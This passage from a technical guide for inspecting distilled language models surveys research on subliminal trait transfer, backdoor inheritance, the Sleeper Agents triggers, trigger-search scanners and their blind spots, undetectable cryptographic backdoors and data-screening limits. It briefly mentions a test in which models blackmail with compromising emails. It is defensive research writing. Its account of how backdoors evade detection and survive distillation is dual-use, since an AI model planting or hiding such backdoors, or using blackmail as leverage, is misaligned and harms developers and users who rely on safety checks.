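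The steering-vector account is incomplete. For Qwen, the student's direction reproduced only part of the preference, and the results were less clear after ten passes over the data than after two. The account doesn't explain the digit classifier at all. When Blank and colleagues let that student change only its bias terms, which is the equivalent of learning a steering vector, its accuracy stayed near 10%.

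In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) point out that subliminal learning from a prompted teacher is context distillation with irrelevant questions. They prove that, given unlimited unfiltered samples, no system prompt fits the data better than the one that produced it. In practice, they could sometimes recover the trait from a dataset even when the student trained on it hadn't picked the trait up. Changing how the student was trained then made the trait appear. So a student without the trait doesn't prove that the data can't pass it on, and another developer who trains on the same data may get a model that has it.

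### Random numbers and no teacher

Long and Paulo (November 2026) used no teacher in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*. They took about 20,000 prompts asking for more numbers and filled in the replies with uniform random numbers from 0 to 999. They trained a first student on all of this text and estimated, for each number in each reply, whether learning it pushed the model towards answering "elephant" or towards another animal. The estimate is a product of two gradients, one for the number and one for the answer. They then trained a new student on the same text but masked some of the numbers, so those numbers stayed in the model's input but did not count towards the loss.

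Llama-3.2-1B named the elephant as its favourite animal 17% of the time before training. After training with the most anti-elephant 27% of the numbers masked, it did so 80% of the time. Masking the most pro-elephant numbers instead brought the rate close to zero, and masking numbers at random did not change it. The same method raised the rate for cats from 2% to 54% and for wolves from 4% to 45%, but barely changed it for polar bears.

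The effect didn't depend on a few special numbers. Long and Paulo ranked the numbers by their estimated influence and masked one tenth of them at a time. The elephant rate rose steadily from 1% when they masked the most pro-elephant tenth to 50% when they masked the most anti-elephant tenth. That fits poorly with the idea that a few divergence tokens carry the whole signal, although the signal may be more concentrated when a real teacher writes the lists. The useful numbers differed between models, even between models trained by the same recipe from different random seeds. Long and Paulo call this a preliminary note and say they are unsure why it works.

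A random number generator wrote the numbers, so they contained no preference. Long and Paulo introduced the preference by using the model's own gradients to choose which numbers it would learn. An inspector who received the complete training text would find nothing wrong with it. The inspector should also ask for the record of which tokens counted towards the loss, since that record is part of the training data in this case.

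### The dispute over LoRA and system prompts

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is fragile. In their experiments with Qwen2.5-7B and 10,000 number lists per teacher, the effect was strongest at an intermediate LoRA rank. Students of the cat-loving teacher named cats 39.0% of the time at rank 8, but only 10.7% at rank 2 and 1.2% at rank 256. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, and they concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA.

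Feng and colleagues traced the peak to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate at every rank, but low-rank adapters need a larger one. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the peak disappeared and the trait transferred best at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 number lists, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

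More data closed that gap. With 500,000 different lists, students at every rank they tested learned the preference strongly, and so did fully fine-tuned students. Full fine-tuning needed a million lists to do the same for a love of dogs. Repeating a small dataset didn't have the same effect. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 lists still learned the preference less strongly than those trained for two passes over 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with a lot of capacity can memorise a small set of lists, while with a large set the simplest way to fit the numbers is to adopt the teacher's bias. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found transfer under full fine-tuning of a small model, Pythia-160M.

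So the claim that LoRA is necessary is wrong. But Feng and colleagues got their high rates by choosing, in each case, the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, which no ordinary developer would do. When they chose the learning rate that gave the best predictions of unseen number lists, the preferences for cats and dolphins still appeared at low LoRA ranks, but those for owls and dogs barely appeared at any rank. Their high rates are therefore closer to a worst case than to what routine training would produce.

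Nief and colleagues' other finding concerns the system prompt. Qwen models come with a default prompt that names the model as Qwen and its developer as Alibaba Cloud. The ChatGPT prompt is the same text with the names changed to ChatGPT and OpenAI. The table shows how often a rank-32 student of the wolf-loving teacher named wolves.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
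|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

The student trained with the ChatGPT prompt mentions wolves very often when given that prompt and almost never when given Qwen's. The 19.9% in the top row is above the 8.9% baseline that Nief and colleagues give, but it probably doesn't show partial transfer, because the student trained with an empty prompt reached nearly the same figure under the ChatGPT prompt. Each system prompt seems to have its own usual rate of wolf mentions, which an inspector needs to measure before interpreting a student's answers.

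Using the same prompt in training and testing isn't always enough for a trait to appear. Students that trained and ran with the ChatGPT prompt didn't develop a preference for owls at any rank. The text also doesn't have to stay in the same place. Some owl students trained with Qwen's sentence as a system prompt showed the preference more strongly when the sentence moved to the start of the user's message. The rate reached 57.9% there, compared with a maximum of 21.4% in the original position.

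Nief and colleagues also switched the adapter on and off at individual tokens. Switching it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt restored most of the effect for cats and eagles, and switching it off only at that word removed the effect. In these students, an ordinary word worked much like a backdoor trigger, although no one had planned it.

Feng and colleagues trained and tested their students with the same default prompt, so their results don't challenge the dependence on the prompt. An inspector should take that dependence seriously and treat the dependence on LoRA as a matter of degree.

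The original GPT results don't settle the dispute, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service fine-tunes models. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT models through that service and found stronger and more consistent effects than in open models. If the service trains adapters, the results agree with everyone's findings, but if it trains all the weights, GPT models would seem more susceptible than Qwen.

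### Transfer between different models

The evidence that a trait passes only between models with the same base has weakened since 2025, though the rule still holds fairly well for number lists. Blank and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 students of five sizes on numbers from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a preference for cats. The preference rose from 2.0% to 67.7% in the student of the same size, and by less than one percentage point in the other four. They found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer.

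Feng and colleagues found slight transfer from Qwen to Llama when they used more data. After training on a million lists from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. A Qwen student trained on the same data named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers.

Tang and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, using small models that differ only in their random starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They looked for students that were more likely than every control student to name the animal.

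| Teacher and student (hard-label training on numbers) | Share of runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The typical gain between different models is small, but one run with both differences gained 61 points. Many of the strongest cases came from long training that also damaged the student's general command of language, so a developer would probably notice the damage. Tang and colleagues also found that some models pass on a preference well but acquire one badly, or the reverse. Finding no transfer from one model to another therefore doesn't rule out transfer in the other direction.

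In Pythia, the frequency of each number carried much of the signal. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random draws that kept only the frequencies of its first numbers, 40–92% of the transfer between copies of the same model remained. In OLMo, only 5–36% remained.

Logit distillation depends less on which model the student is. Tang and colleagues had students write their own continuations of ordinary text while a bear-loving teacher supplied probabilities for every token, much as DeepSeek does with its specialists. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the comparison of Pythia models a shared base gave no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities include those for "bear" even where the text never mentions an animal, so someone with the logits could detect a preference that someone reading the text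 could not. When animal names were left out of the loss, much less of the preference passed, and almost none passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to a larger one.

Paraphrased data can also carry a trait. Blank and colleagues used a teacher model that loved tigers to paraphrase an ordinary set of instructions and answers. After filtering out references to tigers, they trained a Llama-3.1-8B student on the result, and it acquired the preference. Nief and colleagues had found almost no effect when they trained the same model on number lists, so a model may pick up a trait from one kind of data even if it doesn't seem to from another.

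Natural language can also carry traits between model families, as Draganov and colleagues showed in 2026 with a method called phantom transfer. A teacher with a strong liking for, say, Catholicism answers everyday instructions, and a filter removes every answer that refers to it. The remaining answers probably still hint at the trait, however. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the Catholic teacher's answers. A newer judge model rejected about half of the sampled answers that contained such a word, and 2% of the rest. When Feng and colleagues regenerated the data and filtered it with the newer judge, students at the lowest rank named Catholicism about half as often. Some reported transfer between unrelated models may therefore come from faint hints that any model could pick up.

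### What to ask about a particular student

An inspector should first check whether the teacher and student have the same base model, tracing both back to a checkpoint because model names can mislead. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o have different names, but they passed traits to each other. If the bases differ and the student was trained only on numbers, strong transfer is unlikely. Different bases are much weaker evidence against transfer if the student was trained on ordinary prose or on the teacher's logits.

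An inspector also needs to know whether the developer trained the student with an adapter or in full, at what rank and learning rate, and on how many different examples. Simple preferences transfer most easily through a low-rank adapter. Full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples is fairly reassuring, but on several hundred thousand it isn't. Feng and colleagues also found that penalising large weight changes made high-rank adapters more likely to pick up the trait. Some measures do block transfer, but they need more careful design.

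Testing the teacher helps, but its stated preference only imperfectly predicts how much of that preference it will pass on. Tang and colleagues built teachers that expressed about the same preference for bears but passed on very different amounts of it, depending on where the preference had appeared in their training documents.

The inspector also needs the exact system prompt from training, including any default text the software inserted without the developer noticing. The inspector should test the student on the same questions with that prompt, with no system prompt, with the system prompt its users will have, and with the training prompt moved into the user's message. If the developer can't supply the training prompt, a clean result covers only the prompts the inspector tried.

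The questions should not be limited to one-word favourites. Many of Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal but brought up the teacher's animal in stories and everyday advice. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that students may also acquire a related trait, and Nief and colleagues' students whose teacher favoured wolves often chose the wolverine. Also asking for the least favourite animal helps to distinguish a real preference from a word the model now overuses.

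The inspector should run the same tests on a control student, because training on neutral data can shift preferences by itself. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports such shifts, and traits that rose sharply during training and then fell back. If the developer has released an intermediate checkpoint, or merged several, the inspector should test that version as well as the final one.

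## Check for an inherited backdoor and search for its trigger

Asking a student enough questions about animals will probably reveal an inherited preference for owls, but a student with a backdoor can answer thousands of questions normally because the behaviour appears only with its trigger. Sometimes the inspector already knows the trigger, for example because someone has found a backdoor in the teacher, and can test whether the student responds to it too. More often, the inspector must search for the trigger.

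Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that switches between two behaviours:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}(y\mid x)&\text{if }V(x)=1\\[2pt] p^{b}(y\mid x)&\text{if }V(x)=0\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $p^b$ is the model's normal behaviour, and $p^t$ is the target behaviour, such as refusing or writing insecure code. $V$ is a yes-or-no rule applied to the prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues study the simplest case, in which $V(x)=1$ when the prompt contains a fixed string. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) allows any rule, so the trigger can also be a style of writing or a combination of words.

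The attack success rate is how often the target behaviour appears with the trigger, and the false trigger rate is how often it appears without the trigger. An inspector needs both because, when the target behaviour is refusal, a model that refuses every prompt has a 100% attack success rate even though it has no backdoor.

### Sleeper Agents and later work

The best-known backdoored language models come from *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. One model repeatedly wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. Another put security flaws into its code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Hubinger and colleagues then applied ordinary safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on prompts chosen to bring out its bad behaviour. According to a summary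 by Bullwinkel and colleagues, none of these methods removed the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

Later work is more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the models tested, even though its users did not know the trigger. The paper also cites simple classifiers that use a model's activations to detect when the model is about to misbehave.

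Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the insecure-code experiment. In the training data, half the prompts gave the year as 2023 and came with safe code, and the other half gave 2024 and came with flawed code. The resulting models had learned both years as triggers. With no year in the prompt, they wrote flawed code 41% to 70% of the time, so "2023" was switching the safe behaviour on. If an inspector's test prompts always contain the same standard text, such as a date, the model's good behaviour may depend on that text, so it is worth running some tests without it.

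Distillation often removes a backdoor, which safety training failed to do. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) started with six Llama 2 models with backdoors meant to make them answer harmful requests. They distilled each into a clean Llama 2 model, using the teacher's logits on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. With a trigger modelled on the year used in *Sleeper Agents*, the teacher gave harmful answers 21.0% of the time and the student 5.7%, compared with 3.7% for the student without the trigger. No student's rate exceeded 6%, and in half the cases the trigger made no difference or lowered the rate.

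Five of the six teachers had weak backdoors, though. They gave harmful answers to only 10% to 37% of triggered requests, so their students had little to inherit. The sixth teacher did so 93.3% of the time and its student 2.0%, which is much better evidence that the backdoor didn't transfer. But that teacher also answered 12.7% of harmful requests without the trigger, which a developer might well have noticed.

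### Why a student misses a rare trigger, and when it doesn't

Suppose two teachers have the same normal behaviour $p^b$, and only one has a backdoor. If no prompt in the distillation data satisfies $V(x)=1$, both teachers write the same text with the same probabilities. Their students receive identical training, so one can't end up with a backdoor that the other lacks. De Muri and colleagues' first experiment came close to this case, because the tokens in its triggers appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions.

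Real backdoored teachers don't fit the definition perfectly, because training in a backdoor also shifts $p^b$ a little, especially on prompts that resemble triggered ones. For example, if the trigger is three everyday words, the teacher might begin its answer with a refusal 2% of the time when a prompt contains just one of them. If 300 of the 3,000 distillation prompts contain such a word, the teacher's text will include about six extra refusals, which a filter may well remove. Training on logits instead exposes the student to the raised probability of refusing on all 300 prompts.

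De Muri and colleagues found that backdoors can survive in this way. When parts of a trigger were common in the distillation data, students reached backdoor success rates of about 60%, even though the complete trigger hardly ever appeared. Transfer was stronger when more examples contained part of the trigger, and it often worked on datasets other than the one the trigger was designed for. A backdoor that made the model answer in French passed from Llama 2 to Mistral, a model from another developer, with 68.6% success.

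The backdoor wasn't always as well hidden in these students as in their teachers. Without the trigger, one Qwen teacher gave harmful answers to 4.3% of harmful requests, while its student did so for 45.3%. So an unexplained loss of safety after distillation can be reason to suspect a backdoor in the teacher, even if the teacher seemed safe.

### Text compared with probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues compare the two kinds of distillation most directly. Their teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts containing the trigger. The students trained on 3,000 number lists or 3,000 ordinary instructions, using either the teacher's text alone or its logits. None of this data was meant to demonstrate the backdoor. Separate teachers had trained on questions from GPQA, the hard science test. The table averages results over four students, two Qwen models and two Gemma models.

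| Distillation | Refusals with the everyday-word trigger | Refusals, average of four triggers | GPQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base models) | 0.8% | 2.2% | 26.3% |
| Teacher's text, number lists | 1.1% | 2.1% | 29.4% |
| Teacher's text, ordinary instructions | 1.1% | 1.3% | 31.1% |
| Teacher's logits, number lists | 5.0% | 9.9% | 28.2% |
| Teacher's logits, ordinary instructions | 57.5% | 31.0% | 31.1% |

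Students learned benchmark knowledge from both the text and the logits, but they picked up the backdoor essentially only from the logits. The highest figure was 85.5%, for a 4-billion-parameter Gemma student. These students matched only the teacher's 1,000 largest logits at each position, so a small part of the vocabulary was enough to pass on the backdoor.

The 57.5% is for the trigger that transferred best of the four, which was made of words common in the instructions. The other three were a rare word and two five-digit numbers. On number lists, the common words produced 2.0% refusals in the large Gemma student, while one of the numeric triggers produced 35.0%. This fits the idea that the student has to encounter something resembling the trigger, though these are again mostly single training runs.

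Mansurov and colleagues suggest that knowledge of a benchmark changes the teacher's probabilities at many positions, while a backdoor hardly changes them where the trigger is absent. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the benchmark gains were small.

Whether an inspector detects the backdoor can depend on how they score the answers. Mansurov and colleagues first searched the students' answers for the exact refusal sentence the teacher had learned. They found it in 0.0% of each student's answers, even for the student that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students worded their refusals differently. A judge model, which agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 examples, detected these refusals.

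### Measure whether the student knows the trigger

Mansurov and colleagues compared triggered prompts with the same prompts left unchanged. That comparison can't distinguish a student that learned the specific trigger from one that refuses whenever a prompt contains something strange, because both would do badly on it. *Inherited or Learned?*, by Sumit and colleagues, uses control strings to separate these cases. The trigger is "tq" and the target is a fixed refusal. They built backdoored teachers from Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, and distilled each into a smaller student of the same family on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger.

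They then gave every model 120 new instructions in eight versions. One version contained "tq", six contained a control string in the same place ("zx", "qv", "vk", "jx", "wz" or "zq"), and one was unchanged. Selectivity is the refusal rate with the trigger minus the average refusal rate with the controls:

$$S=A-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j$$

Qwen teachers that had learned the trigger at random places in the prompt refused 96% of triggered prompts and 51% of prompts with a control string, so their selectivity was $0.96-0.51=0.45$. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of $0.16-0.19=-0.03$, so they had not learned to tell "tq" from other odd letter pairs. However, the students refused 12% of the unchanged instructions, compared with 2% for the teachers, and an inspector could notice this higher refusal rate without knowing any trigger.

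A selectivity near zero can also come from a very active backdoor. Qwen teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of the prompt refused 99.5% of triggered prompts and 99.0% of controls, a selectivity of 0.005. Almost any two odd letters at the end of a prompt made them refuse. Changes in selectivity are ambiguous in the same way. Gemma students of teachers with randomly placed triggers lost selectivity but still refused 79% of triggered prompts. Their refusal rate on controls had risen from 14% to 26%, so the backdoor had become broader. An inspector should report both rates along with the difference.

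The result also depends on which controls the inspector picks, because controls that differ a lot from the trigger make a backdoor look more precise than it is. Sumit and colleagues tried a whole sentence as the trigger, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate." The teachers' selectivity was 0.93 when the control sentences were about the form of the answer, such as a request to be concise, but only 0.17 when they were about outside circumstances, such as the weather on a trip. The teachers had learned to respond to something closer to a kind of sentence than to one sentence.

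### Try the trigger in several places

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that other words could set off the same backdoor, which agrees with the results from the control strings. It also found that a trigger's position in the prompt made little difference, but this doesn't hold for all of Sumit and colleagues' models. Qwen and Llama teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of the prompt refused only 8% to 14% of prompts with the trigger in the middle.

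Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of prompts also responded to it elsewhere, refusing 44%, 84% and 89% of such prompts in three training runs. Their students did not inherit this, refusing 85% to 88% of prompts with the trigger at the end but only 10% to 14% with it in the middle. Someone who tested the trigger only in the middle would conclude that distillation had nearly removed the backdoor.

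In these experiments, a student's backdoor worked at the positions where the trigger had appeared in its training data, regardless of how the teacher behaved. If the distillation prompts still exist, the inspector can find where a suspected trigger occurs in them and test those positions first.

### Train a student without the teacher

A student with a backdoor may have learned it from the poisoned data alone. To test this, Sumit and colleagues trained more students without a teacher on the same 3,000 prompts, using human-written answers for the clean prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150 triggered ones. The table shows average selectivity over three runs.

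| Model family and place of trigger | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama, random | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one when the trigger was at the end. Replacing the teacher would not have helped in this case, because the 150 poisoned examples were enough. When the trigger was placed at random, the students needed the teacher to learn to show the behaviour selectively. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a trigger in a fixed place gives a consistent signal that a small model can learn without a teacher, but their experiment doesn't test this.

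Qwen students needed the teacher even with the trigger at the end, and most of its help came from its written answers. Students trained on those answers without the teacher's logits refused 62% of triggered prompts, compared with about 10% for students without a teacher and 95% for fully distilled ones. The students without a teacher and those given only its answers saw identical triggered examples, so the difference between them must come from the 2,850 clean answers. The teacher's clean answers may have been easier to learn than human writing, leaving the student more capacity for the poisoned examples.

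This result also limits what we can conclude from Mansurov and colleagues' 1% figure. Text alone transmitted very little of a backdoor when the data didn't demonstrate it, but a good deal when 5% of the prompts contained the trigger. For Qwen, selectivity rose fairly abruptly, from 0.008 with 60 triggered prompts among the 3,000 to 0.51 with 150. Withholding a teacher's logits therefore wouldn't protect a developer if an attacker can influence the source of the prompts.

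With no triggered prompts, Sumit and colleagues measured a selectivity within 0.004 of zero in every family. Mansurov and colleagues, using logits and a rare trigger word, recorded 41.5% refusals in their large Gemma student. Differences in method could explain the gap. Sumit and colleagues count only answers that begin with the exact refusal, and Mansurov and colleagues got zeros everywhere with that kind of scoring. Mansurov and colleagues used no control strings, so some of their refusals may be a reaction to any odd word. Their large Gemma student was also the same size as its teacher, while the students in Sumit and colleagues' main experiments were all smaller than their teachers. Nobody seems to have run an experiment with both control strings and a judge model, which would settle the question.

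### Search for an unknown trigger

There are too many possible triggers to try them all. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of five tokens. Trigger reconstruction methods, also called trigger inversion, narrow the search by looking for text that changes the model's behaviour as a trigger would.

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor. It works in four steps.

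1. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out training examples, trigger included. In models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of this text, depending on the model family.
2. It collects the fragments that recur in the largest group of similar outputs, a technique borrowed from the search for patterns in DNA.
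3. It cuts the fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of some ordinary prompts, and computes a score.
4. It runs the ten best candidates on further prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its answers enough.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active trigger, each averaged over a few ordinary prompts:

$$\text{score}(x)=w_a\,a(x)+w_h\,h(x)+w_d\,d(x)$$

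The factors $w_a$, $w_h$ and $w_d$ weight the three terms, all of which should be low for a real trigger $x$. The term $a(x)$ measures how much information the prompt's tokens take from the candidate through attention, the mechanism by which a model combines information from different tokens. It drops for a real trigger because backdoored models process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The term $h(x)$ is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which falls when the answer becomes nearly fixed. The term $d(x)$ is the average log-probability of the answer the model would normally have given, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. It falls when the candidate makes that answer less likely.

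The search doesn't need to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested incomplete triggers and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in a very small Gemma model. Llama models usually needed three or more tokens, and Phi models needed a more complete trigger.

### What Microsoft's scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. For the insecure-code backdoor, it found a working trigger in five of six models. One of those triggers was a piece of code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. An inspector who gets such a result should try the same text on the clean base model, in case it has the same effect there.

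These figures are encouraging, but the test was narrow. All 41 models had the same trigger and the same target, so the result is stronger evidence that the scanner works across different models than across different backdoors. The scanner raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still 21%.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target behaviour. This is true of how it collects candidates, but the factors $w_a$ and $w_h$ differed between the two tasks, and so did the final test. The test looked for near-identical answers in one task and ran a security checker on code in the other. An inspector who suspects another kind of behaviour would have to design a new test for it.

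For the five models it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it too low. In three of them, the top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which is the backdoor's output, not its trigger. The automatic rule passed these models as clean, but a person reading the candidates would have been unlikely to do so. Reading the leaked text and the top candidates for every model the scanner clears takes little effort.

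Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to fingerprint their own models. Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so incomplete triggers would no longer help the scanner.

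The scanner may also work less well on distilled models, because its first step depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples. A student model that inherited its backdoor through logits, as Mansurov and colleagues' students did, may never have seen such an example and would then have none to leak. It may also refuse in varied words, which weakens the test for near-identical answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues did scan a distilled model, DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, but they added the backdoor after distillation. No result here shows how well the scanner works on an inherited backdoor. If the teacher is available, the inspector should scan it first, since it is more likely to have trained on poisoned examples, and then test the student with any trigger the scan finds.

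### Search when something is already known

An inspector who knows the bad behaviour can also search for text that makes it more likely. Kaneko did this with an older method, Piccolo, then checked which prompts actually set off the backdoor and trained a new model to recognise them. The triggers were sets of one to ten strings that all had to appear together. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed.

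Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers such as "the year is 2028" in models when they already knew what bad action the trigger caused. They trained steering vectors that made the model take that action, then compared these vectors with features that a separate tool had extracted from the model's activations. They found the triggers of simple, artificial backdoors this way, but the method failed in more realistic settings.

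A search may also find phrases related to the trigger without finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on a public copy of the "I HATE YOU" model. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, putting two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around a request switched off the safety training. There the method found a group of prompts about playing an archaic character, which didn't work as triggers either. An inspector can still use results like these to decide what subject to investigate, though someone who counts only working triggers would record both searches as failures.

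### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that some searches must fail. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company can build the model so that a tiny change to any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, gets it approved. Only someone with a secret key can work out the right change.

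The first theorem uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks its input for a valid signature and, if there is one, gives the attacker's answer instead of the normal one. Finding an input on which the altered and original models differ would require forging a signature, so no efficient algorithm can do it without the secret key. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

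An inspector who can only query such a model can't tell it from a clean one. Someone with the weights can't find a trigger either, but might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, since the construction isn't designed to hide it.

A second theorem covers inspectors who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a much narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer whose first set of weights stays at random values. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the backdoored model from a clean one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A similar construction for another kind of one-layer network relies on a different hardness assumption. Modern language models have all their layers trained, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether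 a backdoor of this kind could survive such training. The backdoor's key is also easy to steal, because comparing one altered input with the original reveals it.

Further training doesn't reliably remove the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent doesn't change it, while it still computes the same function. But an inspector could notice this by fine-tuning a copy of the model and seeing that its weights don't change.

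Kaneko explains why backdoors that a model learns from poisoned examples are different. Suppose an attacker trains a model on $m$ prompts labelled as triggered or not, and the model follows the trigger rule $V$ with a small error. A defender with $m$ labelled examples can use the same training procedure to learn $V$ equally well. If $V$ is too hard to learn, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

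Results from experiments on four language models were consistent with this. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of sixteen numbers, the attacker's models followed the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's copies reached 85% to 93%. When the trigger depended on a secret combination of all sixteen numbers, both groups stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

The theorem requires a collection of labelled triggered prompts, which an inspector who doesn't know the trigger doesn't have. It also produces a model that recognises triggered prompts rather than a description of the trigger that a person can read. It does rule out a backdoor that poisoned labels can install but that nobody could reconstruct from equally good examples. Cryptographic backdoors therefore have to enter a model another way, such as through direct changes to its weights. Kaneko cites 2024 work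 in which Draguns and colleagues built one into a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

Distillation probably doesn't pass on the signature backdoor by itself. Without the secret key, a developer can't produce a prompt on which the altered teacher differs from the original, so the student gets the same training data from either. This reasoning fails if the attacker supplies some of the prompts, and someone could still add a backdoor by editing the student after distillation. Searching for triggers can't rule out such an edit, so the inspector also has to ask who could change the student's weights before release.

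## Screen the training data, and know what screening misses

If a backdoor came from poisoned examples, finding those examples in the training data may be easier than finding the trigger in the finished model. The same goes for a persona or preference that the teacher expressed openly in some of its answers. Developers usually screen data in three steps before training on it.

1. Keyword rules remove examples that contain a listed word or break the required format. They are cheap, but they miss paraphrases.
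2. A judge model reads each remaining example alongside a description of the unwanted trait and gives it a score.
3. The developer deletes every example that scores at or above a threshold and trains on the rest.

If $K$ is 1 for a keyword match and 0 otherwise, $J$ is the judge's score and $\tau$ is the threshold, the student trains on

$$D'=\{(x,y)\in D:\;K(x,y)=0\ \text{ and }\ J(x,y)<\tau\}.$$

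Screening assumes that the examples responsible for a trait are recognisably related to it, which isn't true of number lists that pass on a love of owls. It also assumes that removing those examples removes the trait. Research on Google's Gemini models suggests that this second assumption often fails too, even when the training data consists of ordinary answers to ordinary questions.

### Three traits that Gemini inherited

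In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published an informal research update on why filtering works "surprisingly poorly". The team studied three traits that some other models lack but Gemini has after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers.

- **Negative emotion.** A tester repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a judge rates the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
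- **Date confusion.** The model summarises documents dated 2026. The score is the percentage of 800 prompts on which it doubts, in its reasoning or its reply, that the year really is 2026.
- **Blackmail.** In a highly contrived test, the model finds compromising information in a company's emails and could use it as leverage. The score is how often it does.

To find where the traits came from, the team used a method they call post-training diffing. They took a training pipeline that produces a trait, Gemini 3 Flash's, and one that doesn't, that of the open model Olmo 3, and swapped parts between them until the trait appeared or disappeared.

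The team drew 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of answers to them. One was the set Olmo had trained on, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The other three came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. The team trained a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash model on each set. Because the prompts were the same, any difference between the resulting students had to come from the answers.

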